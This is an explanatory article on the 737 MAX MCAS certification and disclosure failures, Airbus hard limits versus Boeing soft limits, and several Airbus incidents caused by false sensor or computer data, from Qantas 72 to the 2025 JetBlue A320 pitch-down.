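In a July 2014 presentation, Boeing explained the purpose of MCAS to Southwest Airlines and noted that engaging the autopilot disabled it. Southwest's pilots did not receive this information, and the presentation predated the redesign.

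On March 30, 2016, Boeing's leaders met at 8:00 a.m. and approved the more powerful MCAS. At 11:16 a.m., Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The Committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. In January 2017, Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that show pilots the differences between the NG and the MAX.

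Muilenburg, still Boeing's chief executive, told the Committee in October 2019 that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and not burden them with system details. That principle is reasonable for a function pilots never have to deal with, but Boeing's hazard assessment relied on pilots to counter a false activation, and in 2012 a Boeing engineer had linked a quick response to knowledge of the system. Boeing defended the omission as late as January 2019. At the same hearing as Muilenburg, John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft, said the company now understood that pilots wanted more information and would add it to the manuals.

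In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution. In the agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its training report, and US airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too. Prosecutors separately charged one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022, and no individual has been convicted of the deception. In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, before any trial.

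### The FAA's risk estimate after Lion Air

On December 3, 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated the risk of letting the MAX continue to fly with MCAS unchanged. According to the Committee, they predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, which they assumed would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years. They took into account the emergency directive of November 2018 and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation.

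The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. The short-term risk may have looked acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until the fix would total roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time would be about 2 percent.

However, this figure depends heavily on what it assumes about pilots. By December 2018, two crews had faced a false activation in service, and one had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but if half of all crews failed to recover, the same calculation would predict about one crash before the fix. The directive should have improved the odds, but it is a lot to expect written instructions to reduce failures from one crew in two to one in 100.

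Even the FAA's optimistic assumption is inconsistent with the grade Boeing gave the hazard. If a false activation occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that a major grade allows, and one crew in 100 fails to recover, there will be one crash every 10 million hours. That is 100 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

FAA officials defended the decision to keep the MAX in service. Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's administrator in 2019, told the Committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident at the time. He later wrote that the agency had known a faulty AoA sensor had triggered MCAS. By the time it issued the directive, he wrote, it had decided that MCAS needed a design change. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said "pilots are part of the system" and that the agency relied on them. Bahrami was not familiar with the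 details of the estimate, and the FAA did not tell the Committee which of its senior leaders had known about it.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two accidents, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, three days after Ethiopian 302 crashed and after other aviation authorities had done so.

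## How do Airbus hard limits and Boeing soft limits divide control between pilot and computer?

The flight computers on modern Airbus airliners normally keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The computers on Boeing's 777 and 787 make the controls heavier near the stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still stall the aircraft. Pilots call the Airbus limits hard and the Boeing limits soft. Both mark the edges of the flight envelope, the range of speed, angle of attack (AoA), load and attitude within which an aircraft is designed to fly. Boeing had used soft limits for two decades when the 737 MAX was certified, but MCAS did not work like either design.

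### Flying through computers

On a 737, cables carry the movement of the control column to the hydraulic actuators that move the elevators. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors instead convert the pilot's movements into electrical signals, computers calculate how far each control surface should move, and actuators carry out the computers' commands. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris trace the company's current family of designs to the A320, which entered service in 1988. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, followed in 1995.

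With computers in between, designers can choose what a movement of the stick means. The rule that turns it into surface movements is the control law. On an Airbus, pulling the sidestick, a small hand controller beside the pilot's seat, does not ask for a particular elevator angle. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, describe the quantity it commands, called C* ("C-star"):

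C* = Δn + (V₀/g)q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate, g is the acceleration of gravity, and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots at which the two terms contribute equally. Airbus uses a version in which the weight of the pitch rate varies with airspeed. When the pilot releases the stick, the computers trim the stabilizer automatically and hold C* near zero, which keeps the aircraft on roughly the same path.

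This reduces the pilot's workload but removes a natural warning. When a conventional aircraft slows below its trimmed speed, the nose drops unless the pilot pulls. On an Airbus, the computers raise the nose instead, without any pull from the pilot. Lift depends on the square of speed, so an aircraft that loses one-fifth of its airspeed needs a lift coefficient 56 percent higher, which the computers supply by increasing the AoA.

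US certification rules require a pilot to pull back on the controls to fly slower than the trimmed speed, and C* does not meet that requirement. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that Airbus added protections at the edges of the flight envelope to achieve an equivalent level of safety. The hard limits therefore helped Airbus certify an aircraft with unconventional handling, much as MCAS helped Boeing meet the rules on column force.

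### The Airbus limits and their values

All the hard limits are active in normal law, the mode in which an Airbus usually flies. After certain failures, the computers change to alternate law, which keeps only some of the limits, or direct law, which has none. Albright (2015) reproduces the values from Airbus's training manual for the A330 and A340:

| Quantity | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
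|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | A maximum just below the stall | Stall warning only | Stall warning only |
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | −1 g to 2.5 g | Same limits | No limit |
| Load factor, flaps or slats extended | 0 g to 2 g | Same limits | No limit |
| Pitch | 30 degrees up (25 at low speed), 15 degrees down | No limit | No limit |
| Bank | 67 degrees | Kept only if roll control is still normal | No limit |
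| High speed | Automatic nose-up command | Overspeed warning only | Overspeed warning only |

The bank limit of 67 degrees follows from the load limit of 2.5 g. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of n = 1/cos φ, which is about 2.5 g at 67 degrees. If the angle-of-attack or high-speed protection is active, the computers reduce the bank limit to 45 degrees, where a level turn requires 1.4 g.

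The computers also resist some maneuvers well inside the limits. If the pilot releases the stick at a bank angle above 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. The pilot has to hold the stick over to fly a steeper turn.

The high-speed protection lets the aircraft exceed its maximum operating speed by a limited amount. Above that speed, the computers add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's command. They also reduce the effect of pushing the stick forward, until it has no effect at about 16 knots (or Mach 0.04) above the maximum. If the pilot releases the stick in a dive, the aircraft slightly exceeds the maximum and then recovers. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the aircraft exceeds the maximum by more but stays below the higher speed for which Airbus designed the structure.

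The AoA limit comes partly from flight tests. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that test crews first switch to direct law and increase the AoA until the aircraft shakes strongly enough to deter them from going further. At higher Mach numbers, this happens at a lower AoA. The crews then return to normal law and adjust the protection so that even a full pull on the stick does not take the aircraft past that angle. The limit therefore depends on both AoA and Mach number, like the MCAS threshold.

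### What happens when an Airbus pilot pulls all the way back

Suppose an A330 is in level flight with the engines at idle and the autothrust disengaged. As it slows, the following happens:

1. The computers raise the nose and trim the stabilizer to hold the flight path. The pilot does not have to pull.
2. The aircraft reaches an AoA that Airbus calls alpha prot. The automatic trim stops, and the stick now commands an AoA instead of a load factor. If the pilot leaves the stick alone, the aircraft descends gently at alpha prot. Staying level now requires a pull.
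3. If the pilot keeps pulling, the aircraft reaches a higher angle, alpha floor, at which the computers normally apply full takeoff thrust. The aircraft starts to climb at a low, fairly constant speed.
4. If the pilot disconnects the autothrust again and holds the stick fully back, the aircraft can reach alpha max, the highest AoA the computers allow.

After step 2, the computers translate the position of the stick into a target AoA. If x is 0 when the stick is centered and 1 when it is fully back, the target is:

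α = α_prot + x(α_max − α_prot)

If alpha prot were 12 degrees and alpha max 16, for example, pulling the stick halfway back would command an angle of attack of 14 degrees, and pulling it all the way back would command 16, the maximum. If a gust pushes the angle of attack above that, the computers have to overrule the pilot and lower the nose while the pilot is still pulling back.

The protection prevents a stall, but an aircraft at alpha max can still sink toward the ground if it doesn't have enough thrust. The pilot can make gentle turns at this angle and can return to the ordinary control law by easing the stick slightly forward.

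At higher speeds, the aircraft reaches the load limit before the AoA limit. By the stall formula, n = (V/Vs)², a wing can reach 2.5 g only above about 1.58 times its stall speed in level flight. If a pilot pulls fully back above that speed, the computers first hold the load at 2.5 g, and the AoA limit takes over as the aircraft slows. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* states that AoA protection has priority over all other protections.

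In *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023), Airbus tells crews to pull fully back "without any limitation" if they suddenly need maximum maneuverability, such as after a ground proximity warning. But if a stall warning sounds, they must immediately begin the stall recovery procedure, because the aircraft may no longer be in normal law. Pulling fully back could save the aircraft in normal law but stall it in alternate or direct law, so pilots need to know which law is active.

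### What the Airbus computers require before they overrule a pilot

In normal law, the computers rely on three air data and inertial reference units, which supply speed, altitude, AoA and aircraft motion. The computers can compare the three AoA readings and reject one that disagrees with the other two. If the vanes read 5, 5.2 and 26 degrees, they can reject the third reading, whose error is about the same as that of the faulty sensor on Lion Air 610.

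Two vanes can reveal a disagreement but not which vane is wrong. A system with two therefore has to shut down when they disagree, while one with three can continue after the first failure. If each vane independently reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000, two or more of the three will do so on about one flight in 3.3 billion. That figure assumes that no single cause affects several vanes at once, but ice can. On an A320 that crashed in 2008, the computers rejected the only working vane because the two frozen ones agreed.

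Airbus also protects against errors in the computers themselves. According to Traverse and colleagues, each flight control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with different software. If their results differ significantly, the computer disconnects its outputs and another takes over. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch, although one is enough.

Airbus uses two types of flight control computer so that one hardware or software fault is less likely to disable them all. An air conditioning failure on one A320 overheated and disabled its two elevator and aileron computers, but not its spoiler and elevator computers. Using two types would not necessarily protect against a false angle-of-attack reading, because working computers that receive the same bad data could all produce the same wrong command. Comparing readings from different sensors is a separate safeguard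 against bad data.

The computers lose authority over the pilot when they lose too many data sources. Traverse and colleagues write that with all three air data units working, the computers enforce the safe flight envelope. With one, they can only partially check that unit's data against independent sources such as an accelerometer, so warnings replace the limits. With none, the aircraft goes into direct law.

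Sources disagree on how many air data failures cause an Airbus to leave normal law. SKYbrary lists a fault in a single air data reference, the part of the unit that supplies air data, among the causes of alternate law, but Airbus says that the normal-law protections remain available after any single failure. Airbus's account is more convincing because its emergency procedure for leaving normal law requires the crew to turn off two of the three references.

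In alternate law, a sustained pull can stall the aircraft. The stall warning sounds at 3 percent above the stall speed, and the computers may add a nose-down command as the aircraft slows, but this may not keep the aircraft below the critical AoA. In direct law, the stick position directly sets the elevator position. The automatic trim also stops, and the pilots' displays show a message to trim manually.

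MCAS, by contrast, kept its full authority even when the two vanes disagreed.

### How to force an Airbus out of normal law

An Airbus pilot cannot cross a hard limit by pulling harder, because the stick can only command values up to the limit. According to Aviation Today, Airbus airliners have no single switch that bypasses the computers. To get past the limits, the pilot has to cut off the data needed by normal law, the flight control mode that enforces them.

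AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) describes how an Airbus crew can stop the computers from enforcing the angle-of-attack limit. The crew turns off two of the three air data references, so the computers can no longer compare three sources. The aircraft then enters alternate law, which does not enforce the limit. AIN notes that false stall warnings are still possible afterward.

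The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required the A330 and A340 flight manuals to include an emergency procedure for abnormal angle-of-attack (AoA) protection. Airbus developed the procedure after two blocked AoA vanes activated the protection on an A321 during a climb. *AD 2015-0089* (2015), an airworthiness directive from the European regulator EASA, describes the incident and warns that in the worst case, pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping.

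Turning off the air data references on an Airbus, like using the cutout switches on the 737 MAX, removes the computer's influence without requiring the pilot to overpower it. Both require the crew to recognize the fault and remember the remedy while the nose is dropping. The Airbus procedure has the advantage that the sidestick still works normally afterward, whereas the MAX's cutout switches left the crew able to move the stabilizer only by hand.

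### How the 777 resists without stopping the pilot

In the chapter *Boeing B-777*, Boeing engineer Bartley (2001) distinguishes envelope protection, which deters the pilot from exceeding a boundary, from envelope limiting, which prevents it. He classifies the 777's features as protection because they do not restrict what the pilot can do. Airbus also calls its functions protections, so the word alone does not indicate whether the pilot can override them.

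The 777 uses a control law called C*U, which adds a speed term to the one Airbus uses:

C*U = C* − K(V − Vref)

V is the current airspeed, Vref is the speed the pilot has selected with the trim switches, and K sets how strongly the aircraft returns to that speed. If the aircraft flies slower than Vref, the computers lower the nose to regain speed, and the pilot has to pull back to stop them. This keeps the feel of a conventional airliner and allowed Boeing to certify the law under the existing rules. The computers still move the stabilizer to relieve the elevators, so the trim switches do not move it directly in normal flight.

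If a 777 pilot slows down with the engines at idle and keeps pulling, the aircraft responds differently from an Airbus:

1. Below the selected speed, the pilot has to pull to hold the nose up, but can relieve the force by selecting a lower speed with the trim switches.
2. At a minimum maneuvering speed, the computers stop accepting lower selections. To fly any slower, the pilot has to keep pulling, and trimming no longer helps.
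3. Near the stall, the column force rises more steeply and the automatic stabilizer trim stops.
4. If the pilot pulls through the extra force, the aircraft can stall.

A Boeing diagram published by the FAA (2022) shows the same order. The pitch trim stops as the column force begins to grow faster, and the force then increases sharply. Boeing's low-speed alerts also include a caution message, a light and a beeper. In the diagram, the autothrottle "wakes up" 8 knots below its minimum speed, which serves a similar purpose to alpha floor on an Airbus.

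Stopping the trim keeps the stabilizer from moving further nose-up as the pilot pulls, so the elevators have less opposing trim to overcome if the pilot eases the column forward. The pilot has to pull harder to approach the stall, but the aircraft is easier to recover.

The 777 also resists steep banks. Beyond a preset angle, a motor turns the control wheel back toward level flight, but the pilot can continue the turn by overpowering it. At high speed, the computers limit the trim speed to the maximum operating speed, so the pilot has to keep pushing the column to fly faster. The two pilots' columns and wheels are mechanically linked, so both pilots can feel this resistance.

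Boeing applied strict standards to the data even though the pilot could override the result. Bartley writes that the computers compare multiple sources for every critical input to the flight control system. A function that has to survive one failure needs at least three sources. For example, the computers use the middle of three readings from the radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If one altimeter fails and the other two then disagree, the computers reject both.

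The three primary flight computers also check one another. Each has three processing lanes that calculate the same commands, and each computer selects the middle of the three computers' results. If the computers cannot support normal mode, they switch to secondary mode, in which envelope protection is inactive. If all three computers fail, the aircraft enters direct mode.

The crew can select direct mode at any time with a disconnect switch on the overhead panel. This removes the primary flight computers from the control path, so the pilots' commands go directly to the electronics that control the actuators. The pilots can also move the stabilizer with two levers on the center stand. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that these levers take priority over the thumb switches in every mode.

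Niedermeier and Lambregts report that the 787 has the same type of pitch law as the 777. Its roll law is closer to the Airbus design because it actively holds the bank angle the pilot selected. Airways, whose account is less detailed, says the 787 kept the soft limits, which pilots can still exceed in an emergency.

### Why Airbus and Boeing chose different limits

Airbus argues that hard limits let ordinary pilots get the most from an aircraft in an emergency. Traverse and colleagues write that a pilot avoiding another aircraft can concentrate on the flight path without worrying about stalling or overstressing the structure. According to the training manual, airline pilots, who are not used to high loads, tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too aggressively. With hard limits, they can pull fully back immediately and reach maximum load in the shortest time.

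John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, made a similar case in Aviation Today in 1999. He said that most fatal accidents involved loss of control or flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Airbus had designed its system to prevent both. He wanted to keep aircraft out of situations in which a pilot would need more than 2.5 g, a load few pilots come close to experiencing in training.

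Bartley says the controls on Boeing's 777 had to behave consistently with pilots' previous training and experience. Pilots can feel from the extra force that they are leaving the normal envelope, but they decide whether to continue. He adds that pilots could move to the 777 from a conventional airliner without specialized training, so the design also had a commercial advantage.

Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that the pilot should be able to exceed the load limit to avoid hitting the ground. Manufacturers design the structure with a safety factor of 1.5, so an aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g should withstand about 3.8 g. Rogers suggested a switch on the sidestick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second.

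Supporters of an override point to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in 1985 after an engine problem. The crew recovered and landed in San Francisco, but the aircraft experienced about 5 g and lost large parts of its tail. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have lowered its nose to maintain speed before the situation became that severe. His answer covers this accident but not an upset caused by something outside the aircraft, such as another airliner's wake. He conceded that designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

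Lauber also objected that another half g could turn an approaching stall into an actual one, and that there was no data on which to base training for such a switch. On approach, an airliner flies at about 1.3 times its stall speed. By the stall formula, the wing can produce only about 1.7 g at that speed, so raising the load limit would not help. Producing 3.5 g requires about 1.9 times the stall speed. Rogers's switch could therefore help in a fast dive, but not in many low-speed emergencies near the ground.

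The two men also disagreed about what counts as normal automation. Lauber compared hard limits to anti-skid systems, which release and reapply the brakes automatically. Rogers answered that a pilot can turn anti-skid off. His main objection was that pilots had no quick way to disconnect the hard limits. Adding one would not make the limits soft, because the computers would still enforce them until the pilot deliberately disconnected the computers.

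### Why MCAS was neither a hard limit nor a soft limit

The 737 MAX has cable-operated elevators and no general envelope protection. Its stick shaker and feel system warn of a stall, but the pilot can keep pulling back on the column. MCAS added one automatic function to this conventional system.

In the same pull-back case, with a correct AoA reading, MCAS made the column harder to pull, much like the soft limit on a 777. Near the stall, the 777 stops its automatic trim and increases the force on the column, and a pilot can get past the limit by pulling harder. The MAX increased the force by trimming the nose down, which was riskier because it reduced how much control the elevators had left. Pulling harder temporarily held the nose up but did not stop MCAS, and after enough nose-down trim, even a full pull could not hold it up.

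MCAS was not a hard limit either, because it did not enforce a maximum AoA. Pilots could reverse its commands with the thumb switches or stop them with the cutout switches. But it could eventually leave them unable to raise the nose with the column, and it did not first compare three sources of data, as Airbus requires before its computers take that much control.

The effect of MCAS could also accumulate. A hard limit caps the current command, and a soft limit adds resistance that depends on how far the aircraft is past the boundary. Each MCAS activation instead added to any nose-down trim the pilots had not yet removed, even if the actual angle of attack never approached a stall.

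MCAS was therefore an automatic trim function that Boeing used to change the feel of the column. The table compares it with the two types of limit:

| | Airbus hard limits in normal law | Boeing 777 and 787 soft limits | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Three air data units, with rejection of an outlier | Multiple sources with comparison, as documented for the 777 | One AoA vane at a time, with no comparison |
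| Authority | Caps what the sidestick can command, and can lower the nose | Increases the force on the controls and stops nose-up trim near the stall | Moves the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees per activation |
| Repetition | Acts continuously at the limit, without adding trim each time | Resists continuously while the aircraft is past the boundary | Can activate again five seconds after the pilot stops trimming, with no limit on the total |
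| Visibility | Colored bands on the airspeed scale mark the AoA limits, but the crew may not notice when protection engages | Pilots feel the resistance and receive visual and aural warnings | The trim wheels turn, but no message identifies MCAS, and the original manuals did not explain it |
| Means of override | No override through the sidestick. The crew can turn off two air data references to leave normal law | Apply more force. On the 777, the crew can also use the disconnect switch | Trim back with the thumb switches, then use the cutout switches. Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot also disables MCAS, but pulling the column does not |

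## What happens when an Airbus protection receives false data?

False data can make an Airbus protection push the nose down when the aircraft is far from a stall, or keep the protection from acting when a stall is close. Comparing three angle-of-attack readings makes both failures rare, but both have happened. In October 2008, false values from a single data unit made an Airbus A330 pitch down twice. In November 2008 and again in 2014, two vanes froze at similar angles, so the flight computers rejected the correct reading from the third. In October 2025, an A320 pitched down with no known sensor fault, and Airbus suspected corrupted data inside a flight control computer.

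### Qantas 72: how one faulty unit got past the checks

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how one of the three air data and inertial reference units began mixing brief false values, or spikes, into its data. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the crew started receiving stall and overspeed warnings.

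Two minutes after the spikes began, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It descended 690 feet in 23 seconds. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again, though not as sharply, and lost another 400 feet.

The faulty unit was sending an angle of attack (AoA) of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. Taking the middle of the three readings would have excluded the false value, and the A330's computers did this for most other data. They treated AoA differently because vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, vanes 2 and 3 can shift together and outvote vane 1 even when vane 1 is closer to the truth. The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

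- If any reading stayed too far from the middle one for more than a second, the computers ignored the air data from that unit for the rest of the flight.
- If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle one, even briefly, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- In normal operation, they limited how fast the value they used could change.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, however, the computers accepted the current average of readings 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing the readings or limiting the change. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with this sequence:

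| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | AoA the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3 degrees | 2.3 degrees |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | 50.6 degrees for less than a second, then normal | 2.3 degrees, held from memory |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6 degrees again | 26 degrees, the average of 50.6 and 2.3 |
| After 1.6 seconds | Normal | Falling gradually from 26 degrees |

To trigger the protection, the spikes had to be short, and one had to be present exactly 1.2 seconds after an earlier one began. A single long spike would have been harmless, because the computers would have rejected the unit after one second. The computers also leave normal law, which switches off the AoA protection, if the angle they are using exceeds 30 degrees. The raw reading was well above that limit, but averaging brought the value below it, so the protection stayed on.

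The computers responded with 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, out of a possible 15. The AoA protection contributed 4 degrees. The other 6 came from a separate function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers and high AoA, a purpose similar to that of MCAS. Both commands lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

After the first pitch-down, the monitoring system detected a mismatch and transferred control of the elevators to another computer. But that computer received the same false data and was controlling them when the second pitch-down began.

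### Why Airbus missed the fault

The flaw came from an attempt to fix a different sensor problem. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected vane 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the logic and added the 1.2-second hold. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while maneuvering, so the computers then had to take a new reading. The change made the system better at handling two bad vanes but left it vulnerable to a single vane that was wrong only intermittently.

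Airbus's safety assessment had foreseen this result but not its cause. It listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and graded it hazardous. The only cause Airbus identified was false AoA data from two units at once, which it estimated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from one unit, but had concluded that the logic could handle them.

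By the time of the ATSB's investigation, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only known case. A single event gives only a rough rate, but that rate is within the limit of one in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and about 36 times Airbus's own target of one in a billion.

The crew regained control because the false command ended. They had no message identifying the air data as faulty, and could not tell whether the aircraft would pitch down again. The captain flew by hand, using the standby instruments and the first officer's display. Twenty-eight minutes after the first pitch-down, maintenance staff on the ground noticed that many of the messages involved the faulty unit, but they suggested turning off a flight control computer rather than that unit. The crew did so, but the warnings continued.

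They landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. In all, 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

The ATSB found that the data unit had probably sent values of other quantities labelled as AoA. It could not establish what triggered this. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the logic so that the same spikes could not cause another pitch-down.

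### When two vanes freeze together

Voting works well when sensors fail separately. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several sensors, and the faulty ones can form a majority.

Even a small chance that one cause stops two vanes outweighs the chance of two separate failures. In the earlier example, each vane failed on one flight in 100,000, and two failed separately on about one flight in 3.3 billion. If one failure in 100 has a cause, such as trapped water, that also stops a second vane at a similar angle, two vanes will fail together on about one flight in 3.3 million, a thousand times as often. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why Airbus's estimate of less than one in a billion for two units giving false data deserves caution. Airbus based it on failure analyses from the units' manufacturers, which may not capture a cause outside the units, such as ice in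 the vanes.

On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321, was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich with 109 passengers. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, one vane stuck at 4.2 degrees at 07:56, and a second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015) places the first failure just after the aircraft climbed out of cloud at about 20,000 feet. The computers did not reject the two stuck readings because they were close together and normal for a climb, and the third vane, which was still moving, became the outlier.

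A reading of just over 4 degrees could trigger the stall protection because its threshold, alpha prot, falls as Mach number rises. The A321's Mach number increased as it climbed, so the threshold dropped toward the frozen readings. At about 08:03 the captain noticed that the band marking the protection on his airspeed scale was rising abnormally. Once the threshold fell below the frozen value, the computers lowered the nose.

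If the vanes had been working, lowering the nose would have reduced the measured AoA and ended the command. The frozen readings did not change, so the command continued, much as MCAS kept activating when its vane's reading stayed high. The descent could also increase the aircraft's speed, which would lower the threshold further. The A321 lost 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

The pilots could hold the aircraft level only by continuously pulling back on the sidestick. According to messages quoted in the interim report of the BFU (2015), Germany's accident investigation bureau, two vanes might have frozen. One message was a proposal to turn off two air data references, with a warning that this would put the aircraft into alternate law. According to another, at 08:57, turning off the second might be enough.

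The crew turned off only that one at 08:59, nearly an hour after the captain noticed the rising band. The BFU reports that the aircraft changed to alternate law, it no longer needed a constant pull, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again. The crew continued to Munich. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* records no injuries or damage.

The BFU's account, which is more specific than some summaries, indicates that the crew turned off only one reference. Those summaries say the crew turned off two, as the later emergency procedure requires. One was enough, probably because the computers had already rejected the third vane's data, so turning off the second reference left them with only one source.

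Grams Luftfartsblogg's *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors In Pamplona Dive* (2015) reports that EASA and Airbus told pilots about the problem and how to work around it while the investigation continued. EASA issued its emergency directive within two months of the incident. Like the FAA after Lion Air 610, it first relied on pilots to disconnect a system that could act on false data.

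### XL Airways 888T: the protection that did not act

Two frozen vanes had caused the opposite failure six years earlier. On November 27, 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T took off from Perpignan, in southern France, with seven people on board. The BEA describes it as a flight to check the A320's systems before XL returned the plane to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease.

Ground workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered two of the AoA sensors. The water froze soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, which draws on the BEA's report, states that both vanes stopped within about two minutes, in almost the same position, and stayed there until the end of the flight.

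The crew had planned to slow down until the AoA protection took effect. A controller refused to allow their maneuvers where they were flying, so they shortened the flight and had to improvise. They later tried the low-speed test on the approach to Perpignan, with little height in which to recover.

As the A320 slowed, its true AoA rose, but the frozen readings stayed near the angle for level cruise. At low speed, the threshold was well above that angle, so the protection never activated. The automatic trim normally stops at the same threshold, so the frozen vanes would also have let it keep moving the stabilizer nose-up. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the crew kept reducing speed and did not recover from the full stall that followed, and all seven people on board died.

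*Hands across the sea* (2011), a BEA conference paper, notes that the crew were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A demonstration that assumes the protection will work may lack both a minimum speed at which to stop and enough height to recover, which a check needs in case the protection fails.

A missed activation is more dangerous on an Airbus than on the MAX because Airbus pilots may deliberately fly close to a stall, expecting the computers to prevent it. On the MAX, a missed activation of MCAS would only have left the control column lighter than intended. Making the Airbus protection harder to activate would reduce the risk of a false activation like the one on Lufthansa 1829, but could make a missed activation like the one on 888T more likely. Detecting that a vane has stopped moving would be a better remedy because it would address both failures.

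### The JetBlue pitch-down and the 2025 recall

JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320, was cruising from Cancún to Newark on October 30, 2025, when it pitched down without a command from the crew. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reproduced in the independent database NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

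Airbus suspected an elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. On November 28, it told airlines to return affected aircraft to an earlier version, L103+. The emergency directive from EASA (2025) made this mandatory the same day. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. *Single Event Upset*, from the space-weather center SIDC, reports that around 6,000 aircraft were recalled.

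Airbus said that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls," as quoted in Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. A high-energy particle can strike a memory cell and change a binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The stored number is then wrong by the value of that digit. If a computer stored an angle in whole degrees, changing the digit worth 1 could turn 2 into 3, and changing the digit worth 32 could turn 2 into 34.

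Particles like these have been a known hazard for decades, and designers normally protect against them. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes landing gear software that Daniels helped write for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect and correct a corrupted copy. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough cross-checking between channels, but acknowledges that this is a guess. The return to older software fits his explanation, because the older version would face the same radiation.

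The cause remains unproven. Wise (2026), in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, reports that investigators found no defect in the sensors and that Airbus engineers believed the computer had wrongly calculated a high AoA. He attributes the error to a particle from an exploding star, whereas Airbus blamed radiation from the sun. The NTSB's preliminary report, published in January 2026, supports neither account and mentions only a concern with the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued that July, still calls a computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

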